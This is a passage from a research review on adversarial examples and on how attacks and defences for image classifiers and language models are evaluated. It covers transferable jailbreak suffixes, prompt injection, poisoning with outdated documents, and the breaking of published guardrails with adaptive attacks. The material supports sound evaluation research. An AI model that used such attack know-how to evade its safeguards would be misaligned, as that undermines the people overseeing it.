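Even if the assumptions hold, the Lipschitz constant is an imperfect measure of security because it is the function's steepest slope anywhere, including places where no real input lies. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function is almost flat around nearly every new input and very steep in a few rare places, so a high Lipschitz constant doesn't imply that an attacker can fool the model on a typical input.

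### Proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable

Two papers from 2018 bound the distance to an adversarial example more directly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the artificial task of telling whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. They proved that if a model misclassifies even a small share of the inner sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error.

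In d dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the upper tail of a normal distribution equals the error rate. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. With an error rate of one in a million, it is 0.21. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the sphere was 1.25 apart.

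The result follows from the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator. Errors are furthest from other points when they form a cap around one pole. But even a cap that covers 1% of a 500-dimensional sphere extends almost to the equator, so most points are near the cap.

The theorem doesn't apply to a model that makes no errors. On this task, a simple network trained on 50 million points found an exact solution and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples.

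Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the cube. Then a random image from that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

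1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. The original theorem has a misprint, 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects it from the proof.

For an image with 200,000 pixel values, ε = 10 is an average change of about 2% of the brightness range. At that ε, the exponential is so small that the bound stays above zero for any U up to about 10^138. But densities in high dimensions can be even larger. If a class avoided only the brightest 0.2% of the range in each of the 200,000 values, U would be at least 10^173 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

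Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST images by copying each pixel into a block does not make classification fundamentally easier to attack, even though it increases the number of dimensions. They conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is "ill-posed" because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how distance is measured.

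### Whether real images have the assumed geometry

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real images cluster. For each class in three image collections, they fitted a box around the images and calculated its volume as e^(−λd), where a larger λ means tighter clustering. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80. With that value, Shafahi and colleagues' bound exceeds zero only if the attacker changes pixels by about half the full brightness range. The attacks in the study typically needed changes of 1% or less.

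The measured boxes are probably too small, because the team had only 300 original photographs per class of seeds and produced the 30,000 it needed by flipping, cropping and filtering them. But for the bound to work against a 1% change, λ would have to be below about 0.0003, and a few thousand more photographs are unlikely to lower it that far.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution increased, as the theory had predicted. For one classifier on the seed photographs, the average squared change needed for an ASR of 90% fell tenfold from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. The proof can't explain this trend, because these images don't meet its assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

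*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. Real images appear to meet this condition, but robustness also requires the classes to be far enough apart.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimated directly how much robustness the geometry allows. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, they looked for the arrangement of errors on CIFAR-10 that would leave the most images out of an attacker's reach. With an ordinary error rate of about 5% and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, they found one that left 93.7% of images safe. An earlier search method, from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), had found only about 82%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier reached 73.71%, so this kind of geometry doesn't account for the remaining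 vulnerability. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, while an artificial set of errors covering 1% of the data was 6.59 away.

These estimates give the limit on robustness that the geometry permits. It may be impossible to train a classifier that reaches this limit, because the errors would have to be arranged as favorably as the estimates assume. When *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) added the requirement that errors fall on images with uncertain labels, as real classifiers' errors tend to, the estimated limit for CIFAR-10 fell.

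### The condensing law

In *Condensing Law of Security Information*, Tan, Cui and colleagues (November 2026) apply the language of bounds to a much broader claim, that performance on security tasks peaks at a finite model size and then gets worse. They reason that attacks often show up as anomalies, such as a malformed web request, which a small model can't interpret, while a large one infers the intended request so well that it repairs the anomaly internally and loses the evidence. The idea is reasonable, and Howe and colleagues described earlier evidence on whether scale helps or hurts robustness as unresolved.

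The argument uses three quantities. Capability, K, is the information that the model's parameters hold about normal data. Retention, R, is the share of the input's information about the security label that remains in the model's internal representation. The repair error, e, is the chance that the model fails to restore the clean text. Tan and colleagues prove three theorems about these quantities, but each is weaker than the law requires.

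| Theorem | What it proves | What the law needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate repair requires high capability. | Higher capability leads to more accurate repair. |
| 2 | Retention is below a limit that falls as repair improves. | Retention itself falls. |
| 3 | The error rate on the security task is above a limit that rises as retention falls. | The error rate is lowest at some finite size and rises beyond it. |

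Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on retention, so actual retention could rise even as the bound falls. For example, if the bound drops from 90% to 60% as models grow, retention could still rise from 30% to 50%. Theorem 2 also assumes that the internal representation depends on the input only through the repaired text, which builds the loss of information into the model.

For the most common security question, whether an input is an attack or not, the limits are also trivial. The two bounds are:

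R ≤ (e × log₂|Λ| + 1) / I

error rate ≥ (H − 1 − I × R) / log₂|S|

|Λ| is the number of possible clean texts and |S| the number of possible labels. H is the uncertainty of the label in bits, and I is the number of bits that the input reveals about it. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so I is at most 1. The limit in Theorem 2 is then at least 1 even if repair is perfect, which allows the model to retain everything. In Theorem 3, H − 1 is zero or negative, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at least some number no greater than zero.

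More labels help only a little. The data set in the paper's first experiment has 19,304 harmless items and 11,763 attacks of four types, nearly all of one type. Treated as five labels, these carry 1.14 bits. Theorem 2 then allows retention of at least 87% with perfect repair. Theorem 3 never guarantees an error rate above 6.2%, while always answering "harmless" would give one of 38%.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence against falling retention, at least as Tan and colleagues define it. The paper proves that standard language models almost always give different prompts different internal representations, before and after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same representation. If no two inputs share a representation, no information about the label is lost, and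 R equals 1 at every model size.

A model may still make that information hard to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the internal states identify the input, but that recovering it efficiently is difficult. A better version of the law would therefore define retention as the information a classifier of fixed size can extract, a quantity the existing theorems don't cover.

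Tan and colleagues define usable security information as K × R. To get a peak, they multiply a lower bound on K by an upper bound on R and find the maximum of the result. That product is neither a lower nor an upper bound on K × R. For example, if K is at least 2 and R is at most 0.5, the product of the bounds is 1, but K × R could be 5 (K = 10, R = 0.5) or 0.2 (K = 2, R = 0.1).

The resulting curve isn't meaningful for a yes-or-no label either, because a peak at any positive repair error requires retention above 100%. The repair error stated for the peak is twice what the paper's equation implies, though this doesn't affect the rest of the argument. If R is 1 at every size, K × R grows with K and has no peak. Even a real peak in K × R wouldn't establish a peak in performance, because Theorem 3 links the error rate to R alone.

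### The experiments behind the condensing law

In their first experiment, Tan and colleagues gave harmless and malicious web inputs to Pythia models of different sizes. They averaged the internal representations of each group and measured the distance between the two averages at the 8th and 12th blocks of the network. The distance fell as model size increased in all eight attack conditions. Pythia is suitable for comparing model sizes because all its models trained on the same data in the same order. However, results from one model family are not independent confirmations.

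How easily two groups can be separated depends on their spread as well as the distance between their averages, so a smaller distance doesn't imply less information. Groups whose averages are 10 apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 10, but groups whose averages are 1 apart are easy to separate if each has a spread of 0.1. The comparison also mixes the effect of model size with that of relative depth, because the 12th block is near the end of a small model but much earlier in a large one.

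The second experiment plots the scores of twelve current models on one security benchmark against their parameter counts. The benchmark has 1,000 items, drawn equally from code, network traffic, system logs and records of AI agents' actions. Scores rose with model size and then fell. Tan and colleagues fitted one of the twelve, StarCore, separately because its developers had fine-tuned it on a special data format. This is sensible, but it leaves eleven models for the main curve, which differ in much more than size. One weak large model could produce the decline. The paper doesn't compare the peaked curve with one that rises and levels off.

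In the body of the paper, Tan and colleagues label their law a conjecture, introduce the multiplication of bounds with "loosely speaking", and call the product K × R "an ansatz, not a consequence" of their theorems (an ansatz is a formula adopted as a guess). The abstract is worded much less carefully, presenting the theorems as approximately implying the law and saying that experiments "validate" it. Many readers will see only the abstract and mistake a conjecture with two suggestive plots for a proved and tested result.

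A proper test would use models of many sizes trained on the same data. Researchers would train the same small classifier on each model's internal representations, at the same relative depth, and measure how well it detects new kinds of attack. They would separately measure how often each model restores the clean text. If the proposed mechanism is right, detection should get worse beyond some size, and should worsen most for the attacks that large models repair best. It should not get worse for attacks that leave nothing to repair. The researchers would also have to predict the best size before testing the larger models, because otherwise, if detection kept improving with size, they could always claim that the peak lies at a size nobody has trained.

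## Whether a result holds across models, data sets and time

Every experiment uses particular models and data sets at a particular time, so a claim about "language models" or "image classifiers" treats the tested ones as a sample. Unlike pollsters with a list of voters, researchers have no list of all language models to sample from, and they usually pick ones that are free to download, cheap to run or well known. A reader therefore has to ask which population the sample could represent before asking whether it is big enough. A test of twelve open models with under 10 billion parameters is fair evidence about other small open models but weak evidence about a commercial chatbot, which may have different safety training and added filters.

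### Why twelve models can count as three or four

Models in the same family share most of their training data and design, and often their safety training. An attack that works on one will probably work on the others for the same reason, so each further success adds little evidence that the result holds across models in general.

Suppose researchers test an attack on 12 models, four from each of three families. The attack success rates (ASRs) of models in the same family have a correlation ρ of 0.8, which means that 80% of the variation in ASR lies between families and 20% within them. For n models in families of m, the variance of the average ASR is

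variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of the ASR from one model to another. With independent models, ρ is zero and the bracket equals 1. Here the bracket is 1 + 3 × 0.8, or 3.4, so the average is as uncertain as one taken over 12/3.4, or about 3.5, independent models. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size.

| Families | Models in each | Models tested | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.8 |
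|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Testing ten times as many models from the same three families barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed 3/0.8, or 3.75. Spreading the original 12 models over six families nearly doubles it.

If the ASR has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models, treating all 12 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either side of the average. Using the three family averages instead gives about 46 points either side, partly because three numbers are too few to estimate the spread well. The correlation of 0.8 is invented, and the real one will differ from attack to attack. Researchers can estimate it from their own results, but only roughly if they have three families.

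Shared data and design are an advantage when testing the effect of model size, because they hold everything else fixed. The 72 models in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues all came from one team's training recipe, so they suit a test of whether a result holds across sizes. However, they count as only one family when judging whether the result holds for other developers' recipes. If results from models in the same family have a correlation of 0.8, the family provides no more evidence than 1.25 independent models would, however many models it contains.

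### Many prompts do not make up for few models

Precise measurements of individual models can still provide little evidence about models in general. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compared newer models with older ones from the same family on a measure of epistemic honesty. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs, and each pair's confidence interval excluded zero. Those intervals describe uncertainty about each pair, but a claim about newer models as a population rests on a sample of four pairs.

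If each pair were equally likely to favor the older or the newer model, all four would still agree in direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so no result from four pairs could have reached the usual 5% threshold. That takes at least six pairs, for which the probability is about 0.03. The paper appropriately reports a consistent direction without claiming a general effect. The preregistered plan had eight pairs, but four were lost. The provider no longer offered one old model, two new ones could not run with their reasoning switched off, and another model did not return answers reliably. A planned sample of models can therefore shrink for reasons related to the models themselves.

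### Tests for a claim about many models

The most informative check is to leave out one model family. Suppose an attack's average success rate is 80% on family A, 76% on family B and 12% on family C. Predicting C from A and B gives 78%, far above the actual 12%, so the result doesn't carry over to new families. Holding out one model at a time could hide this, because a prediction for one model in family C would look good if it could draw on the family's other three.

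The same example is a reason to report each model separately, because the overall average of 56% describes none of the three families. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gives separate results for twelve models that received an outdated document along with each question. Despite its name, this attack does not alter the training data. The models were less accurate on facts that had changed recently than on ones that had changed long ago, and the difference was significant for 10 of the 12 after a correction for multiple tests. In every combination of model and subject, a single outdated document overturned some answers that the model had previously got right. The share overturned ranged from 17% to 35% for software questions and reached 91% for medical questions put to one Llama model. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly unaided, but adding one outdated document to each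 question overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Separate results let readers check whether the strongest model is vulnerable, which an average would not. The twelve models are still fewer than twelve independent cases, since the Llama, Qwen and GPT families each contribute at least two.

Researchers should test the largest model last, after fixing the attack, the judge and the prediction, so that it serves as a held-out point like those used to test a scaling law. If they test it early and then adjust the attack until it works, they have designed the attack partly on that model, and it is no longer held out.

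The paper also has to state the population its claim covers, for example "open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2025 and tested in English". Readers then know which models would count as counterexamples. Otherwise they are likely to apply the result to any model, a mistake that some researchers call the surrogate fallacy.

### How "universal" came to mean every model

In 2016, "universal" meant only that one small change v altered a single classifier's answer on most images:

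P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x, and 1 − δ is the share of images the attacker wants to affect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed such changes for six networks, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The changes altered between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on 50,000 images not used to compute them.

They then tried each network's change on the other five networks and called the results "doubly universal", though only "to some extent". The attack transferred best between closely related networks. The changes altered 72% to 74% of labels between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between CaffeNet and VGG-F, compared with 39% to 64% for all other combinations, which averaged 49%. Testing only the closely related pairs would therefore have greatly overestimated how well the attack transfers. Names are a poor guide to which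 networks are closely related, because VGG-F behaved much more like CaffeNet than like the other two VGG networks. The 30 transfer results also came from only six networks, so they are far from 30 independent observations.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" concludes that a perturbation computed on VGG-19 would probably fool an unknown network. That perturbation changed at least 53.6% of labels on every other network tested, but VGG-19 was one of the two networks whose perturbations transferred best. The perturbation computed on GoogLeNet changed at most 46.2% of labels on any other network.

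Training an attack on several networks at once doesn't guarantee success on all of them. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained an attack on three CIFAR-10 classifiers together. It caused an error rate of 49.9% on one of them, VGG-19, compared with 66.6% for an attack trained on VGG-19 alone. In their abstract, they describe a universal perturbation as one that causes an error on "any input", which is stronger than both their formal definition and their results.

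In 2019, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, by Wallace, Feng and colleagues, applied the word "universal" to attacks on text, still meaning universal across inputs. The triggers are short strings that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a data set. Unlike backdoor triggers, they don't require tampering with the training data. One trigger cut a model's accuracy on a class of logic questions from 89.94% to 0.55%.

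In a 2023 paper, four researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, called their attacks on chatbots "universal" and "transferable". They had built a string of text using two sizes of one model, Vicuna. The string worked on a wide range of harmful requests, and it also got harmful answers from ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and several open models. This showed that a working attack existed for each of these systems. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, one of the four, Matt Fredrikson, makes the broader claim that people can attack even a trillion-parameter commercial model by studying smaller open ones.

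Some of the targets were also related to the source model, Vicuna. Its developers had fine-tuned a Llama model on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and the targets included ChatGPT and a later Llama model. Success across the targets is therefore weaker evidence of transfer to unrelated models than their number suggests.

Meade and colleagues responded in 2024 with *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, which tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak this way, and much more robust than models aligned by fine-tuning alone. "Universal" had earlier meant that one string worked for many requests, but by then its meaning had changed. Meade and colleagues describe a belief that triggers are "universally transferable", so that one built on a single model can jailbreak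 others. Their results refute the claim that such a trigger works on every model, but not the 2023 finding that some triggers worked on ChatGPT, or the older claim that one string can work for many requests. The paper later received a milder title.

Transfer also depends on how good the attack is, so a failure to transfer is weak evidence that a model is safe. By 2025, better methods of searching for such strings had raised the average ASR of attacks built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 18.4% to 50.3% across a set of other models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), who include one of the researchers behind the 2023 claim, conclude in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that attacks do transfer within and across models, but that success depends on the model, the request and the string. Their conclusion describes a tendency, which fits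 all of this evidence better than "universal" does.

### A few small image collections

The choice of data sets can restrict a claim as much as the choice of models. For *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 publicly available image classifiers trained on 42 data sets. Of these, 245 came from research on trustworthy machine learning, mostly studies of adversarial examples. Most of the 245 were trained on one of three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The two CIFAR sets are related, since both were selected from one larger set of photographs.

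The models that security researchers train for their own experiments are also often less accurate than they could be. In well-known papers on two kinds of privacy attack, the target models averaged 69.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while public models that others had trained to perform well averaged 78.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to limited tuning. Researchers studying an attack have little reason to spend weeks improving the target model.

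Testing an attack on poorly performing models can lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it on well-trained ones. One study examined model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model from its answers. Among well-trained public models, the attack did worse on the more accurate ones, but among poorly performing models from security papers, it did better on the more accurate ones. A researcher who had only the second group would wrongly tell developers that improving a model makes it easier to steal.

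A result can also depend on the number of classes in the data. In membership inference, another kind of attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Earlier work had found that the attacker did equally well with a model's full list of class probabilities and with only the top three. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that the top three worked much better. A study confined to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, could not have found this.

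Defences have the same problem. Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors, flagged 20.9% of the public CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN ones as backdoored. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that these models were clean, and inspecting the supposed triggers confirmed that the detections were false alarms. At a 20.9% false alarm rate, a team that tried the method on five independent clean models would have about a 31% chance of seeing no false alarms.

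Even a large public collection contains groups of related models. The 910 classifiers belong to 60 types. If those types were equally large and models within each type had the same correlation of 0.8, the collection would provide about as much information as 74 independent models. That is far more than most papers have, but all of the models are image classifiers, with designs dating from 2012 to 2022.

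### Old models in new papers

The sample can also differ from the population because its models are older. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing language models and found a median model age of 474 days at publication. Of those published in 2026, 68.7% evaluated models at least a year old. In 2024, the median model age was 226 days for preprints and 504 days for journal articles.

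A model can change while keeping the same name. A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, reported in VentureBeat's *Not just in your head* (2023), found that GPT-4's success rate on one question about prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Over the same months it became more resistant to jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the drop was not evidence of lost capability, because the model now responded differently to certain prompts and slightly different ones would bring out the same ability. Their objection applies to any study that reruns old prompts on new models, since an old jailbreak, for example, may fail on a new model only because of its wording.

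### How long findings last

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, made the broadest attempt so far to measure how well findings about language models hold up over time. They took 50 widely cited findings, on subjects from arithmetic to jailbreaks, and repeated each one's set-up on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect against the model's release date, then divided the line's value for September 30, 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A result of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared.

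A finding counts as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had strengthened. Many of the expired findings were errors that newer models no longer make. In 2023, for instance, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but recent models rarely invent citations. The findings that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgement, such as the tendency of models acting as judges to favour their own answers.

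The findings on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes, fell into the weakened group. This means that more than a fifth of the original effect remains when researchers repeat the original set-ups. New attacks might work better, so this result doesn't measure how secure current models are.

The definition of expiry suits questions of capability better than questions of security. If an attack's ASR fell from 80% to 16%, the finding would count as expired, but an attacker with ten independent tries would still succeed at least once about 83% of the time. The trend line also averages over models, and Queen and Zou say that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some of them. If an attack still had an ASR of 80% on four of the 20 models and never worked on the other 16, the average would again be 16%, but users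 of those four models would be as exposed as before.

The percentages are also rough. If the 50 findings were a random sample of all published findings about language models, the 95% confidence interval for the expired share would be about 31% to 58%. But Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers are more likely to fix well-known failures, so less well-known results may last longer.

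Newer models also don't resist every attack better. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu et al.) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5, Llama and Qwen and found that upgrades often brought no improvement. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but did worse on inputs altered to cause misclassification or false statements. The Llama 3 models did much worse than others on all the tasks. These models are mostly older than the ones Queen and Zou tested, so both results can be right. Defenders still can't assume that an attack published two years ago has stopped working.

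### Whether a paper about named models can expire

One can reasonably object to the word "expired", because Walters and Wilder reported what ChatGPT did in 2023 and no later model can change that. A paper about named models makes no claim about their successors, so only the generalisation that readers drew from it expires. Of the five kinds of claim, the existence claim still holds even though the universal one fails.

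The objection applies to papers that limit their claims to the models they name, but many do not. Turner (2026), in a comment also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 article in *PLOS One* which concludes that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. According to its methods section, all the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the article acknowledges this limitation in its discussion. *Frontier Lag* estimated that about half of abstracts in AI evaluation generalise in this way, so Queen and Zou are testing claims that papers often make.

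Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, suggests looking for behaviour that all the tested models share, since it may be generic, whereas a ranking of named models will soon be obsolete. This is sound advice for generalising across developers, but it helps less with generalising over time, because models released in the same year share many training methods and much of the same web data. An attack that works on every model released in 2026 may stop working in 2027 if it depends on something that all developers change.

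A claim about future models needs a sample that includes several model generations. Researchers can fit the trend to the older models, write down a prediction for the newest and then test the prediction, just as they would hold out a model family. They have to save old models before providers withdraw them.

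## Whether a defence holds against attacks that were not tried

Testing an attack on more models gives a better estimate of how well it works on average, provided the models are not too closely related. Testing a defence against more attacks does not give the same kind of estimate, because real attackers do not pick at random from the researchers' list. They choose whatever works best, and may invent a new attack to beat the defence.

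A defence that holds ten known attacks to an average success rate of 1% could still fail against an eleventh 95% of the time. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed and tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so those attacks may well work badly against a new one. The low success rates may therefore show only that the new defence differs from the old ones.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat a defence's success against known attacks as a stand-in for the real goal, which is low error on the worst input the threat model allows. Tuning a defence against known attacks may bring no progress towards that goal. They used a different kind of attack to reduce the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero.

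An average ASR also doesn't show how many images the attacks break in total. If attacks A, B and C each break a different 30 of 100 images, the average ASR is 30%, but an attacker who tries all three breaks 90 images. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it.

### Adaptive attacks and what to report about them

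An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. It has to be designed after the defence is completely specified, and only the threat model should limit it. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. If researchers then change the defence, they need a new attack designed for the new version.

A paper has to report what the attacker knew. The usual assumption, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle, is that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret, such as a key. According to Carlini and colleagues, the secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet this standard, but keeping the choice of filter secret does not.

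The paper also has to report the attacker's effort. Nguyen and colleagues ask for the number of answers the attacker could collect, the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping, and a matched baseline. If an attack gets five answers per request, the baseline should be the unchanged request asked five times. Effort can change the verdict even when the threat model stays the same, as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) showed for a defence that alters a model's outputs to stop anyone from training a good copy on them. The defence seemed to work in the original test, because copies trained on heavily altered outputs did worse than a model that had not used them at all. That conclusion depended on how fully the copier used the powers the threat model allowed.

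### Signs that an attack failed for the wrong reason

An attack may fail because the defence works or because the search for a harmful input went wrong. Many attacks on image classifiers rely on gradients, which indicate how small changes to an image affect the model's error. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, so the search gets lost and the model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues call this effect "obfuscated gradients". They and Carlini and colleagues list results that should make a reader suspicious, including these:

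| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attacker without access to the model's internals does better than one with access. | The attacker with access could have used the same method. |
| Random changes succeed where the attack failed. | A working search should beat luck. |
| Allowing larger changes does not increase success. | A larger limit gives the attacker many more options. |
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on the changes. | The attacker could replace the whole image. |
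| Doubling the number of search steps increases success. | The search had not finished. |

The paper that introduced one image defence showed the first of these signs. It reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model. Athalye and colleagues then reduced the accuracy to 30%. The defence had been added to adversarial training, which achieves about 50% alone, so it had made the model easier to attack.

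A more direct check is to run the attack on a model known to be vulnerable, like a positive control in a laboratory test. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) slightly modify the defended model so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the permitted range, then run the defence paper's original attack on it. If the attack misses these examples, it is too weak to support a claim about the unmodified defence.

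The original attacks failed this check for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. When an attack fails the check, there is no good evidence for the defence, though the defence may still be strong. A defence may also be weak even if the attack passes, because an attack that finds planted examples can still miss natural ones.

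A stronger attack would not expose every mistake in an evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studied a guardrail, an added layer meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests. The guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on the text in one of its internal slots, with the same attack, prompts, defence and judge. Authors therefore also need to state what information was available to the defence during scoring.

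### How published defences have fared

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as resisting an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. They circumvented six completely and one partly. The remaining two were both forms of adversarial training. Under attack, one classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the other classified only 15% correctly even though the attacker's changes to the images were half as large.

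Defences continued to fail after adaptive attacks became common in their evaluations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers including an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team circumvented all thirteen defences it examined without new technical tools, even though almost all had faced adaptive attacks in their original papers. Authors had often reused an attack that was adaptive for an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own.

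"Circumvented" here means that accuracy fell well below what the authors claimed, so a circumvented defence may still be of some use. Most of the thirteen, though, added no robustness at all. The team picked them to illustrate different strategies, so they are not a random sample of defences. Even if they were, 13 failures out of 13 would be compatible with a survival rate of up to about 21%.

Language-model defences have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences it tested. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

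Adversarial training has lasted longer than other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it is still robust in tests but scales poorly with model size, gives little protection outside the threat model used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The evidence for AI agents is thinner because, according to *Agentic AI Security* (2025), most studies still test defences only against fixed attacks. Given this record, a low attack success rate reported by a defence's own authors is weak evidence until someone else has seriously tried to break the defence.

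### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose an attack fails in all 300 independent attempts. The 95% upper limit on its success rate p is the value at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A defence can therefore block every attack in a test and still be almost certain to fail against an attacker who makes more attempts than the tester did.

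| Attempts in the test, all failed | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of a success in 500 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 4.9% |

The true success rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But to show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the tester must make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will, and all of them must fail. The tester can also use 99% confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small drug trials, which raises the limit after 300 failed attempts to 1.5%.

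The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true when requests differ in difficulty. Repeating an input doesn't help an attacker if the defence always responds to it in the same way. If the defence is randomised, an input that failed once may succeed later, and *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that adding randomness can directly increase the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

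More importantly, the limit applies only to the attack that was tested. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial detects no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For a defence, thoroughness matters more than the number of attempts, because 30,000 failed attempts with a weak attack put no limit on how often a strong attack would succeed.

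### What a certificate covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated set will alter the model's answer. The proof covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they stay inside the set.

The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add random noise to each and return the class that the underlying classifier chooses most often. If that class has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change shorter than R can alter the answer:

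R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

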